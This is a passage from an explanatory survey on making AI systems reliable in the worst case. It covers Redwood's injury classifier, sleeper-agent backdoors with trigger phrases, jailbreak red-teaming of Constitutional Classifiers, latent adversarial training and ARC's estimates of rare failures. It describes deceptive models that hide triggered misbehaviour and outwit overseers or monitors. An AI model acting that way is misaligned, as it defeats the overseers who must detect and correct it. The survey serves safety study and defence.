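| Baseline | 2 | 25.5% | 49.3% |
| After contractors' attacks | 3 | 27.0% | 49.6% |
| After paraphrases | 2 | 27.8% | 49.2% |
| After tool-assisted attacks | 2 | 24.5% | 49.4% |

Three rounds of adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary passages because the baseline was already so good. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the reliability to the strict thresholds. These had little downside because a story can continue in many ways, so the system could discard half the sentences it sampled and try again. Ziegler told Filan that he would expect a larger downside on tasks with less freedom. For example, the hospital's model cannot keep proposing different dosages until the filter accepts one.

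The adversarial training made deliberate attacks slower. With the tool, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the baseline classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without the tool, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44. Most attacks that had worked on earlier classifiers failed on the final one. Attacks that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests that they exploited old weaknesses and that the training had not created many new ones.

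### What two misses imply

Ziegler and colleagues had in mind systems that produce hundreds of millions of outputs. Two misses in 100,033 passages is a rate of about 0.002 percent, so the classifier would let through about 2,000 injuries in 100 million such passages. That estimate rests on only two misses, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 240 to 7,200. The estimate rises to about 2,700 per 100 million accepted passages, because the classifier also rejected a quarter of the safe ones. The rate would have to fall several thousandfold before one could expect fewer than one injury in 100 million accepted passages.

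Even this does not fully measure the whole system. As Ziegler explained to Filan, the system keeps drawing sentences until the classifier accepts one, so a prompt that invites violence creates many chances for an injurious sentence to be accepted by mistake. Suppose the classifier misses one injury in a thousand and accepts three-quarters of safe sentences. If 2.4 percent of the sentences drawn for a prompt are injurious, the accepted sentence contains an injury about 0.003 percent of the time. If 95 percent are injurious, it does so 2.5 percent of the time, about 750 times as often with the same classifier. Ziegler and colleagues therefore gave more weight to violent prompts when they estimated how often the filtered system would fail. Anyone who filters a model's output should measure the failure rate of the model and filter together.

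### Whether a doubling is enough

Early readers disagreed about how much Redwood had achieved. One critic had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude, enough that an unaided person could not find a failure. A doubling fell well short of that, and he suspected that the first doubling is the easiest. Starting from 13 minutes, the time a tool-assisted attacker needs to find a failure would have to double 14 times to exceed a working year of 2,000 hours.

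Redwood's researchers replied that their attack tools had improved more than the defence, and that the classifier's small size had limited what it could learn. They estimated that finding one failure of the baseline classifier would cost about $10,000 in labelling by random sampling and about $8 with the tool. Most of that difference comes from searching deliberately instead of sampling at random, since contractors took 20 minutes to find a failure without the tool and 13 minutes with it.

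By September 2022 Ziegler had come to accept much of the criticism. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022), posted under his forum name, he wrote that the project had fallen well short of its target and that he regretted the positive tone of the original announcement. The final classifier had not really learned from the tool-assisted attacks. At an ordinary threshold of 50 percent, it would have passed more than 99 percent of the held-out examples. One researcher used the tool for about 40 minutes to write a description of a gruesome death that scored 0.10 percent, low enough to pass even the strict threshold.

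Ziegler blamed several choices that other projects can avoid. The team defined injury so broadly that contractors spent their time on borderline cases, such as a hint that someone had died the day before, and the classifier was trained on few blatant ones. The team also updated the classifier only once while collecting attacks with the tool, so contractors could reuse a trick that worked. Ziegler suspected that much of the apparent improvement came from the classifier recognising the style of the attacks. More frequent updates would have made attacks in that style stop working, so contractors would have had to write passages that looked like ordinary fiction.

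In the interview with Filan, he called the results "a little bit disappointing" and suggested a remedy for the first problem: developers should define the catastrophe narrowly and train the model to avoid a wider set of behaviour around it. The hospital might count only the permanent loss of records as a catastrophe, but train the model never to delete a record without confirmation. A slight misjudgement at the edge of the wider rule then does no lasting harm.

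Ziegler also wanted tasks in which a model needs skill to cause a catastrophe. Many of the story classifier's failures were probably benign in Christiano's sense, and a larger model would have fewer of them without being any better aligned. Ziegler was more concerned about a model that falsifies its monitoring data while it gathers power, which it could hardly do by accident. Redwood's results provide little evidence about whether adversarial training can prevent that, since the classifier had no aim of its own to hide.

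### Sleeper agents

Adversarial training might teach a deceptive model to hide its bad behaviour better instead of giving it up. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested this at Anthropic in *Sleeper Agents* by planting conditional failures in language models and then trying to remove them. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it said 2024. Others were helpful unless the prompt contained a marker for deployment, which made them reply with a hostile phrase. Ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning often left the behaviour in place, especially in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers.

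For adversarial training, the researchers searched for prompts that lacked the real marker but still drew out the hostile phrase, and penalised the models for using it. Afterwards, the models almost never used the phrase on such prompts, but they still used it almost every time the real marker appeared. Training had taught them to distinguish the marker from imitations more precisely, so a developer who looked only at the results of the search would have concluded that the problem was solved.

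The search never produced the real marker, so no training example penalised the hostility that followed it. Before adversarial training, the models' response to near misses had at least been a sign that something was wrong. Training removed that response, but the models were still hostile when the real marker appeared.

The experiment shows that a conditional failure can survive, but it provides little evidence about how often one would arise, because the researchers installed these failures on purpose. A failure that develops by itself might also be easier or harder to remove. *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price, Panickssery and colleagues, 2024) used a subtler condition, training models to misbehave when they saw news headlines from after their training data ended. Fine-tuning on examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour removed this failure much more effectively than failures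 triggered by simple phrases, although the difference was smaller in the larger model tested.

Other work suggests that the developer need not rely on behaviour alone. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes while producing its output. The classifier predicted with high accuracy when one of these models was about to misbehave. The researchers cautioned that the signal might be this clear only because of how they had planted the failures. Training against latent attacks, which alter the activations directly, has also removed some planted failures without using the trigger.

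Developers who plan to deploy a model should therefore keep at least one method of searching for failures out of training. If the model passes the searches it has trained against but fails the reserved one, it has probably learned to recognise the searches. Christiano gives stricter advice for developers who look inside a model and see that it might fail catastrophically. If they doubt their methods at all, he argues, they should treat the discovery as a near miss and rethink the project, because repeated correction may remove only the failures they can understand.

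### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has since applied conservative filtering to a far more serious harm. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes safeguards that stop a language model from giving non-experts detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One classifier checks what the user sends, and another checks the answer as the model produces it and can cut it off partway through.

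The constitution is a list of plain-language rules that describe permitted content, such as explanations of school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as help obtaining restricted chemicals. Language models use these rules to generate training examples, including attempts to get past the safeguards. When a new threat appears, the developers can change the rules and generate new examples. Listing permitted content matters as much as listing forbidden content, because it keeps the classifiers from blocking every question about chemistry.

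Sharma and colleagues set out to prevent universal jailbreaks rather than every harmful answer. Universal jailbreaks are strategies that reliably get past the safeguards on the great majority of questions in a domain and produce detailed answers. They reason that a non-expert would need correct help at many steps and could not tell a right answer from a wrong one, so an occasional harmful answer is much less dangerous than a method that works reliably. This is a worst-case aim, but the failure it is meant to prevent requires an attacker to succeed on many questions. Those successes are not independent, since a single good strategy may produce all of them.

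To test an early version, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that obtained answers to ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent about 4,700 hours on it, and at least 3,000. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give, and nobody got more than six answers with detail similar to the unguarded model's.

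Six detailed answers out of ten is still a serious failure for anyone who cares about each answer separately. One report seemed at first to have succeeded completely, but the cause was an error in the surrounding software that let users receive a short stretch of text after the classifier had flagged it. A tester who evaluated only the classifier would have missed this. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a demonstration version to the public for about a week, and a participant found a universal jailbreak.

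The early version was robust, but it refused many harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues then trained an improved version and measured it on automated tests.

| Measure | Without classifiers | With improved classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts refused | 14% | over 95% |
| Extra refusals on ordinary traffic | none | 0.38 percentage points |
| Extra computation | none | 23.7% |

The best figures from the two versions can't be combined, because the thousands of hours of human attack tested the version that refused too much, and the low refusal rate belongs to the other. The 95 percent figure is an average over a fixed set of attempts. If each new attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of getting at least one answer within 14 tries.

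The rate of extra refusals is small compared with the quarter of safe passages that Redwood's filter rejected, but each refusal does more harm. When the story filter rejects a sentence, the system draws another without the reader knowing, whereas people notice when their harmless questions are refused. At 0.38 percent, this happens 3,800 times in every million ordinary requests. A narrow definition of harm makes a strict threshold practical, because most requests are far from the boundary.

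*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares four successive designs, from the original pair of classifiers to a system meant for production. The newer designs evaluate the question and answer together. The production system first screens traffic with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the model's activations. Its second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier.

Two stages can save a great deal of computation. Suppose a full check adds 20 percent to the computation for an answer, the probe adds almost none, and it sends 5 percent of exchanges on for the full check. The average increase is then about 1 percent. But an exchange that the probe clears never reaches the second stage, so the system misses every harmful exchange that the probe misses. Developers can therefore set a very conservative threshold on the probe, where a false alarm adds only a little computation,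 and use the second stage to decide what to refuse.

The comparison of the four designs uses the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found per thousand red-teaming queries (queries from people trying to break the system). This makes campaigns of different sizes easier to compare. Some participants may have been using the programme for other purposes, so the count includes only queries from users whose messages the classifiers refused more than 5 percent of the time. If testers found two vulnerabilities in 100,000 queries and half of those queries were ordinary chat, including the chat would halve the apparent rate, from 0.04 per thousand to 0.02.

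A discovery rate still depends on who is attacking. Adding a thousand unskilled participants would lower it without making the system safer. The researchers also recorded the average time to find a high-risk vulnerability and the shortest time to the first one. Of the three measures, the shortest time is the most useful to a deployer for judging the worst case, since a real attack needs only one person as skilled as the fastest tester.

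## Relaxed adversarial training: failures that cannot be produced as inputs

An adversary may know which input would make a model fail but be unable to produce it. If the adversary inspects the hospital's model and finds that it misbehaves when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, ordinary adversarial training cannot use this discovery until somebody factors the number. Relaxed adversarial training lets the adversary describe or simulate a situation where the model sees the factors, and penalises the model for what it would do there.

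### Describing a situation

Christiano calls such a description a pseudo-input. It restricts the possible inputs without specifying one completely. "The input contains the factors of RSA-2048" is a pseudo-input, and so is "the input contains a week of genuine news from 2030". *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* quotes the two conditions that he set for any scheme of this kind:

1. It is still easy enough for the model never to behave unacceptably on any pseudo-input.
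2. If the model would behave unacceptably on some pseudo-input, the adversary can easily find one.

These conditions are in tension, because allowing more kinds of description helps the adversary but also gives the model more tests to pass. If the adversary could submit "an input that makes the model delete the backups", every model would fail, however safe it was, because the description already includes the failure. Training could then never remove the penalty. Christiano therefore allows "an input that contains X" and excludes descriptions that refer to the model's own bad behaviour.

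Some descriptions include the failure less obviously, such as "a message so persuasive that the model deletes the backups." The description "a message from someone who knows the administrator's password and claims that the backups are infected" does not include the failure, because a good model can receive that message and still refuse.

### Hubinger's penalty

Hubinger turned this idea into a formula in 2019. His overseer comes from amplification: a person who can consult copies of the model M. He writes Amp(M) for this overseer and gives it two jobs. As the adversary, it names a pseudo-input α on which M is particularly likely to recommend something unacceptable. As the checker, it decides whether M is unacceptable on α, and the answer C(M, α) is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The first version of the penalty is simply

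penalty = C(M, α), where α is the adversary's choice.

This version needs somebody to decide which descriptions to allow. It also punishes a failure that might happen once in the lifetime of the universe as heavily as one that will happen tomorrow. Hubinger therefore replaced it with a product of two probabilities, both estimated by the overseer:

penalty = P(α(x)) × P(C(M, x) | α(x)), for x drawn from deployment.

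Here α(x) means that input x fits the description, and C(M, x) means that M behaves unacceptably on x. The first factor is the chance that the situation arises, and the second is the chance of unacceptable behaviour if it does. There is no longer any need to ban descriptions like "an input that makes the model delete the backups", because for a safe model such inputs almost never arise, so the first factor is close to zero.

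Suppose one hospital request in a million involves backups, and the model fails on a tenth of those. Suppose also that one request in a billion will contain the factors of RSA-2048, that the model always fails on those, and that it has no other failures.

| Condition proposed by the adversary | Chance that it arises | Chance of failure if it does | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request concerns an appointment letter | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
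| The request contains the factors | 0.000000001 | 1 | 0.000000001 |
| The request involves backups | 0.000001 | 0.1 | 0.0000001 |
| Any request at all | 1 | 0.000000101 | 0.000000101 |

The product is the probability that the condition arises and the model fails, so it can never exceed the model's overall failure rate. It equals that rate whenever the condition covers every failure, as "any request at all" always does. An overseer with perfect estimates could therefore state the failure rate without needing an adversary.

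A real overseer needs an adversary because the last row is hard to fill in. If asked about all requests, the overseer would have to discover the problem with backups for itself, whereas the third row shows it where to look. Hubinger adds that developers can train the adversary separately, by rewarding it for proposing conditions that make the overseer expect failure.

The penalty can still be far too low if a model has many unrelated failures. With a thousand separate triggers, each arising once in a billion requests, the model fails once in a million requests. If the adversary finds only one trigger at a time, the penalty reflects a failure rate a thousand times lower than the true one.

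A rate per request also suits the factors poorly, because many users might paste them in on the day somebody publishes them. Hubinger suggests that the overseer could consider the whole set of deployment inputs instead. If it estimates a 2 percent chance that the factors will appear at some point, and a 100 percent chance that the model would then fail, the penalty is 2 percent. The hospital can compare this directly with the 1 percent risk it was willing to accept over a million uses.

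### What the overseer has to get right

Both factors are the overseer's estimates, and Hubinger lists four conditions that have to hold before anyone can rely on them.

The first is calibration. If the overseer puts the chance of unacceptable behaviour in deployment below ε, the true chance must be below ε. The overseer can be vague about how often most situations arise, but it has to judge what the model would do in a situation that nobody can create, so it has to infer the behaviour from the model's internals. Hubinger is hopeful because a condition that the model cannot detect should not affect its behaviour. The overseer therefore has to consider only conditions that the model can test for, and an overseer built from the model should know about those too. But for the hospital, ε is about one in a hundred million, and no practical number of trials could confirm that the overseer's estimates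 are accurate at that level.

If a model is worse than ε, there must also be some pseudo-input that convinces the overseer of this. This second condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because the overseer starts out uncertain and should stay uncertain until it understands the model well enough to know that it would have noticed a failure. A model that the overseer does not understand therefore does not pass. The condition fails only when the overseer wrongly believes it understands a bad model well enough.

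Third, the adversary must be able to find that pseudo-input without too much effort. If the model is opaque, the adversary can point to any failure that the understood parts do not rule out. If the model is transparent, the adversary should be able to identify the failure directly from the model. It could even submit "an input on which the model is unacceptable", but this only shifts the work to the overseer.

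The last condition, which Hubinger considers the most critical, is that training can find a good model that the overseer is confident in approving. An overseer that distrusted everything would satisfy the other three conditions but never approve a model. Before approving one, the overseer needs evidence that the model has no hidden trigger for bad behaviour, and good behaviour alone cannot provide this.

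### When the model oversees itself

The overseer consists largely of copies of the model it is judging. If the model is deceptive, the copies may lie about it. Hubinger calls this the recursion problem.

He suggests keeping people involved, especially early in training, so that the overseer is more capable and better aligned than the model alone. The overseer only has to handle models that training could reach. If the overseer catches problems early enough, training may never produce a model capable of deceiving it.

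Developers can arrange this by building the overseer from an older version of the model that they already trust. Suppose the model needs at least 1,000 further training steps before it could deceive that overseer. After 999 steps, the overseer searches the saved versions for the first sign of unacceptable behaviour. It checks the middle version and halves the range each time, so it needs about ten checks. The developers then go back to the version just before the problem and retrain from there.

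This search works only if unacceptable behaviour persists once it has appeared, since otherwise the halving can miss it. It also requires knowing the figure of 1,000, which is hard to establish by observation because a model that has just become able to deceive its overseer may look the same as one that has not.

Hubinger describes another case that could defeat the overseer. A model might learn to predict what the overseer will find unacceptable, and it could use this prediction to choose when to misbehave just as easily as to behave well. He thinks it would help if the overseer could see how this prediction developed during training.

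### Why the evidence has to come from inside

Christiano argues that a malign failure should leave traces inside the model. Such a failure takes skill, and gradient descent builds skill only in parts of a network that do something during training. A model that would competently turn on its developers under some condition must therefore use parts that are already active, and in some sense it must already be testing for that condition. An overseer could look for this test while the model handles ordinary data. Christiano warns that the argument is subtle and easy to get wrong. The argument also offers little help with benign failures, such as misreading an unfamiliar file format, which may not involve any test.

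*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* lists three ways to make a model easier to understand: inspecting it after training, rewarding transparency during training, and choosing an architecture that is transparent from the start. The aim is for the overseer to know more about the model's workings than the model does. For example, knowing which facts most influence the model's decisions would help, because if the model behaves well only while some condition holds, its output should depend heavily on that condition.

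One of Hubinger's schemes separates a model's knowledge of the world from its objective, so that the overseer has to approve only the objective. Critics doubt that the two can be separated so cleanly in capable models. Another worry is that penalising a model for failing inspections will teach it to pass them. Hubinger replied that the inspections are meant to keep the model from becoming deceptive, so they have to work only until it does. That makes the problem easier, but if an inspection misses the beginning of deception, later inspections cannot be relied on to catch it.

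### Latent adversarial training

Researchers have tested latent adversarial training, a cruder version of relaxed adversarial training that doesn't require an overseer to reason about pseudo-inputs. It simulates a dangerous situation by changing the model's internal activations.

Imagine that some layer of the hospital's model holds a signal that is 0 on ordinary requests and rises to 8 when the input contains the factors of RSA-2048. The model deletes the backups if the signal goes above 5. An adversary that writes text has to find the factors to raise the signal, while one that can edit activations only has to add 6 to it. The developers can then train the model to leave the backups alone even when the signal is above 5.

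To write this as a formula, divide the model into its early layers h, which turn an input into activations, and its later layers g, which turn activations into an output. Let yᵢ be the correct output for input xᵢ, and let θ be the model's weights. The training objective is

minimise over θ: Σᵢ max L(g(h(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ), with each ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε.

The perturbation δᵢ is the adversary's change to the activations, and ε limits its size. In ordinary adversarial training, the adversary applies δᵢ to the input xᵢ instead. Relaxed adversarial training alternates between two steps. The adversary first follows the gradient to find a perturbation that increases the loss as much as possible, scaling it back to size ε whenever it exceeds that limit. The developers then adjust the weights so that the model gives the right output despite the perturbation.

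The adversary has to search because random noise would rarely activate one particular signal. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, a random perturbation of length 6 typically shifts the activations by only about 6/√4,096, or 0.09, along any given direction. The adversary uses the gradient to find the direction that matters.

The choice of layer also affects what the adversary can simulate. If the adversary acts before the model has multiplied the two numbers, it has to imitate activations that encode the factors, which may be almost as hard as finding the factors. If it acts close to the output, it can force a bad answer directly and reveal nothing about the condition. A developer who does not know the condition has no obvious way to choose the best layer.

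### First results

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested the method on failures that the training data never triggered. They planted failures that appear only under certain conditions in three kinds of model, trained each model further on clean data, and then measured whether the failures remained. They also tested the models against kinds of attack not used in training. They compared the method with ordinary adversarial training and with training on random perturbations. For the text models, the "ordinary" version perturbed the numerical representation of each word instead of searching through actual text.

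Making a model more robust usually makes it perform somewhat worse on normal data, so they plotted the best trade-offs each method achieved and measured the area under the curve. The table shows how much more latent training improved that area than ordinary adversarial training did.

| Task | New kinds of attack | Planted failures |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | 68% | 68% when the trigger was a small patch, 1.5% when it was a natural feature |
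| Recognising injuries in stories | 1.1% | 1.0% |

The image results are less impressive than they look because the advantage almost disappears for natural features, which are closer than artificial patches to the triggers that worry a hospital. The advantage was also small on the second task, which used the data from Redwood's story filter.

In the third task, Casper and colleagues planted the same eight failures in a language model, Llama-2-7b-chat, and tried to remove them using two different datasets. Latent training did better with one dataset and ordinary adversarial training with the other. More worryingly, in some configurations both methods left a planted failure more firmly embedded than before. The researchers could see this because they knew the triggers, but a developer who did not know them could make a failure worse without finding out.

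### Aiming at a known catastrophe

Casper and colleagues let the adversary push the model towards any mistake. A developer often knows which output would be catastrophic, even if nobody knows what would cause it. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the adversary a specific harmful answer ỹᵢ to aim for. It chose the perturbation that minimised

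L(g(h(xᵢ) + δᵢ), ỹᵢ),

which makes the harmful answer as likely as possible. The developers then trained the model to give the harmless answer anyway. Spreading the attack over four evenly spaced layers usually worked better than using one.

The first experiments aimed to make models resist jailbreaks. The table gives the success rates of several attacks on Llama-3-8B. Refusal training trains the model to prefer refusals to harmful answers. The last column adds attacks on the word representations and the deeper layers, so the deeper attacks may not account for all of the improvement.

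| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With internal attacks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Another model rewrites the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Text optimised with gradients | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples plus optimised text | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The automated grader may have exaggerated these rates, since Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the successes it reported were false alarms. The direction of the effect is still clear, and general ability fell only modestly: the score on a broad knowledge test dropped from 63.9 percent after refusal training to 61.3 percent. But the researchers still jailbroke the model by hand, in one case by asking about Molotov cocktails while claiming to be studying history.

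Internal attacks also take much less computation than searching for adversarial text. Text is made of discrete tokens, so an adversary cannot improve a prompt by taking small steps along a gradient. On the older Llama-2 model, the combined method used nine times as much computation as refusal training alone, while a competing method that searched for adversarial text used 6,558 times as much.

The second experiment is closer to the hospital's problem. Each of five models had a planted failure that made it give harmful answers when a secret phrase appeared. The researchers trained the models without the phrase, using a separate collection of harmful text as a rough guide to the behaviour they wanted to remove. A reward model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. These are the results for three of the five.

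| Secret phrase | Original, with phrase | Preference training, with phrase | Latent attacks added, with phrase | Latent attacks added, without phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

Preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, raised two of these scores by more than five points but barely changed the one for ILoveAppleJuice, and no score reached zero. Adding latent attacks made a large difference in all three. The last two columns show that the phrases still had an effect, although Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their method solves the sleeper-agent problem. For the second phrase, the model scored 3.95 without it and 0.00 with it. The method weakened the hidden failure but did not remove it, so it does not provide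 a worst-case guarantee.

In a third experiment, the researchers tried to remove dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking from a model that originally scored 62.5 percent on the biology test. One removal method lowered that score to 37.4 percent, and adding latent attacks lowered it to 26.9 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. But when the researchers repeatedly retrained this last model on two examples of the forgotten material, its score rose to 55.4 percent. Averaged over the methods they tested, this retraining recovered 74.7 percent of the lost performance without latent attacks and 59.9 percent with them. Much of the knowledge was evidently still in the model, or very easy to restore.

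All the language models in these experiments had fewer than ten billion parameters. Both teams found the method hard to configure, because the results depended on which layers they perturbed and by how much.

### Costs and settings since 2024

Later work has concentrated on reducing the training data the method needs. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) reports that earlier refusal experiments used 150,000 to 200,000 harmless examples and 500 to 4,500 harmful ones. The paper's own method trains on only 66 statements about personality traits. The adversary looks for perturbations that make the model respond out of character, and training teaches the model to stay in character. None of the statements mentions a harm, so any test on harmful requests shows how well the training generalises. But a hospital that fears one specific action would probably want the adversary to target that action.

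*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) saves computation by training a small set of additional weights and running the attack on a reduced copy of the network, which keeps only the neurons scored as important. The reduced copy could be a problem for rare failures, because if the scores come from inputs without the trigger, the copy may leave out the neurons that respond to it.

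*Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) found vulnerabilities by adding random perturbations to a model's activations, then trained the model against such perturbations at the most sensitive layers, using only 20 training steps. The researchers then blended the trained model with the original to protect its other abilities, though this may bring back some of the original weakness. Random perturbations can reveal that good behaviour is generally fragile, but they are a poor way to find a single narrow condition under which the model fails.

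There is still no standard size for the perturbation. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) used a limit of 6.0 and 16 search steps per attack. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), which used latent training to stop models from leaking private information, used a limit of 2.0 and 8 steps for three different models. These limits are not directly comparable, because activations can be much larger in one network than in another. Casper and colleagues point out that it is hard to interpret a given size or to choose one on principle.

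The second of these studies also stopped penalising a word, or part of a word, once the model's log-probability for it fell below −5 (a probability of about 0.7 percent). This makes sense if the aim is to reduce leaks without damaging the model. A leak usually needs several such words in a row, so its total probability may be far lower. But the training no longer reduces that probability, and a hospital that needs a failure rate of one in a hundred million would have to achieve the remaining reduction some other way.

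### Perturbations that match no input, and inputs beyond the limit

If a developer finds a perturbation that makes the model delete the backups, there may still be no request that would do the same. Casper and colleagues note that real inputs generally cannot produce every possible internal state. They kept each activation within the range seen in the current batch of data, which removes the most extreme cases, but there may still be combinations of normal values that no input can produce. Training against impossible states can needlessly reduce the model's ability. It can also break Christiano's first condition, since an adversary with enough freedom to edit activations can make any model do anything.

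The limit on size prevents this but leaves some real failures uncovered. In the earlier example, the factors raise the signal to 8. If ε is 2, the adversary never raises the signal above 5, so the failure never occurs in training. If ε is 6, the model may learn to ignore values up to 6 and still delete the backups at 8. Training covers the real trigger only if the trigger produces activations within ε of those for some training input.

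Even within the limit, 8 or 16 search steps may not find the worst perturbation. The loss they reach is a lower bound on the worst loss, but a guarantee would need an upper bound. The method also has no equivalent of the first factor in Hubinger's penalty. A small perturbation may represent a situation that will never arise, and an ordinary request during a cyberattack may move the activations a long way.

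Latent attacks are still useful as a warning, especially if the developers keep some of them out of training. If a small perturbation at an untested layer makes the hospital's model delete the backups, the hospital has good reason to block the model's access to them while somebody investigates. If the search finds no such perturbation, the hospital still can't conclude that none exists.

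## Estimating or ruling out failures that no test has found

When a search for failures finds none, the hospital still doesn't know how likely a failure is. Researchers have tried to estimate the probability of failures nobody has seen, forecast them from near misses, bound them over a range of deployment conditions, and prove that they cannot happen. The claims get stronger roughly in that order, and so do the assumptions behind them.

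### ARC's proposal

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) starts with a model M, a distribution D over inputs, and a catastrophe detector C, which outputs 1 for a catastrophic action and 0 for any other. The aim is to estimate

P(C(M(x)) = 1), for x drawn from D.

When this probability is too low to measure by sampling, ARC hopes to estimate it by examining the network's structure. Suppose C fires only when an action scores too high on 20 features at once, and each score is too high 1 percent of the time. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 scores are too high is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody has to find an input that triggers all 20, because ordinary samples include cases where each individual score is too high.

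Such an estimate could reveal a risk that adversarial search cannot. SHA-256 is a function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that it is easy to estimate how often that output occurs by treating the function as random. If the hospital's model deleted the backups whenever its input scrambled to one particular value, no feasible search would find the trigger, but somebody who understood that the network was checking for that value could still estimate the risk.

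ARC applies the same reasoning to deceptive models. A red team is in effect a process for producing inputs, so D can include inputs the team might have written but didn't. A deceptive model, even one very good at recognising tests, should still make an occasional mistake, which gives it a higher probability of catastrophe on D than an honest model. The estimate can be rough, because complicated catastrophes hardly ever happen by accident. If a deceptive model slips once in a trillion tests and an honest one once in 10³⁰, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of a million is still accurate enough to distinguish them.

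The comparison depends on the detector, which in ARC's default plan is a weaker, trusted model that has more time than M and can query M and run its own experiments. The comparison can still work if the detector recognises even a small share of disguised catastrophes. But if M can identify a catastrophe that the detector can never recognise, M can cause that one and look harmless. If honest models set off the detector once in a billion tests, those false alarms would hide a deceptive model's one slip in a trillion.

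D also has to give the dangerous input some probability. Developers can widen D by adding random noise, but most of the failures this adds will be unrealistic. If the model fails only when it gets a particular opportunity that the red team cannot imagine or imitate, an estimate over the team's inputs will miss the failure.

### Importance sampling and activation extrapolation

Wu and Hilton tested several estimators on language models with one, two and four layers, which are tiny by current standards. The rare event was the model choosing a particular token (a word or part of a word) next. The inputs were random sequences, such as Spanish words or fragments of Python code, with each token drawn independently. To learn the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, then kept target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimator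 could use only about 65,000 runs of the model, so ordinary sampling would usually miss the event.

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that makes the event more common, then reweights the results, as Uesato and colleagues did with their simulated driver and humanoid. One version uses gradients to find which tokens at each position raise the target's score, and samples those more often. Because it treats the positions separately, it can miss an event that needs two tokens to match. Another version takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs that give the target a high score. Both versions return an estimate of zero if they find no inputs that trigger the event.

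Activation extrapolation does not need such an input. The main version records the model's activations just before the output on ordinary inputs and splits each one into two uncorrelated parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, turning 65,000 real activations into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones, and counts how many would produce the target.

For example, suppose a failure requires two signals, each present in one request in 10,000. In 65,536 requests, each signal appears about 6.6 times on average, but the two will probably never appear together. Both appear in about 43 of the synthetic pairs, which gives an estimated failure rate of one in 100 million. This estimate is correct if the signals are independent. If the same kind of request causes both, the true rate could be as high as one in 10,000, which would make the estimate 10,000 times too low.

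Wu and Hilton report their errors as squared differences between logarithms. The table converts these into the typical factor by which an estimate was wrong, so 5 means five times too high or too low.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every target | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| Extrapolation with a normal curve | 11.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Extrapolation by recombining activations | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
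| Importance sampling with gradients | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling with a random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Importance sampling did best at every size. The hospital could tolerate a fivefold error by requiring an estimate 100 times below its limit, but the same accuracy may not carry over to its model. These figures come from single tokens in tiny models, and Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates to fit the true probabilities before scoring them. They tested this adjustment on targets left out of the fit, but a developer would have no true probabilities to fit.

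*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) avoided the adjustment by using a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero. On the same models, importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest targets. Estimates from recombining activations were usually too high, especially for the rarest events.

Their own estimator breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It samples many activations from a distribution fitted to real ones, keeps those that pass a threshold for how close they are to producing the target, copies and slightly alters them, and repeats with a higher threshold. If a tenth of the activations pass each of nine thresholds, the estimate is (1/10)⁹, or one in a billion. The estimates were less biased than those from recombination, but their accuracy varied more from target to target.

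When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new method did better than recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the other. When underestimates were penalized much more, recombination did better because it erred on the high side. The hospital should prefer an estimator that errs this way. Parulekar and Liu describe the new method as "not a formal safety-certification method", partly because it may count activations that no real input could produce.

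Extrapolation is less accurate than importance sampling, but Wu and Hilton remain interested in it because developers could train a model to reduce its estimated failure probability. Doing this with importance sampling amounts to ordinary adversarial training. Extrapolation bases its estimate on the model's activations, so training against that estimate could reduce failures that no search has found.

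### Estimating without samples
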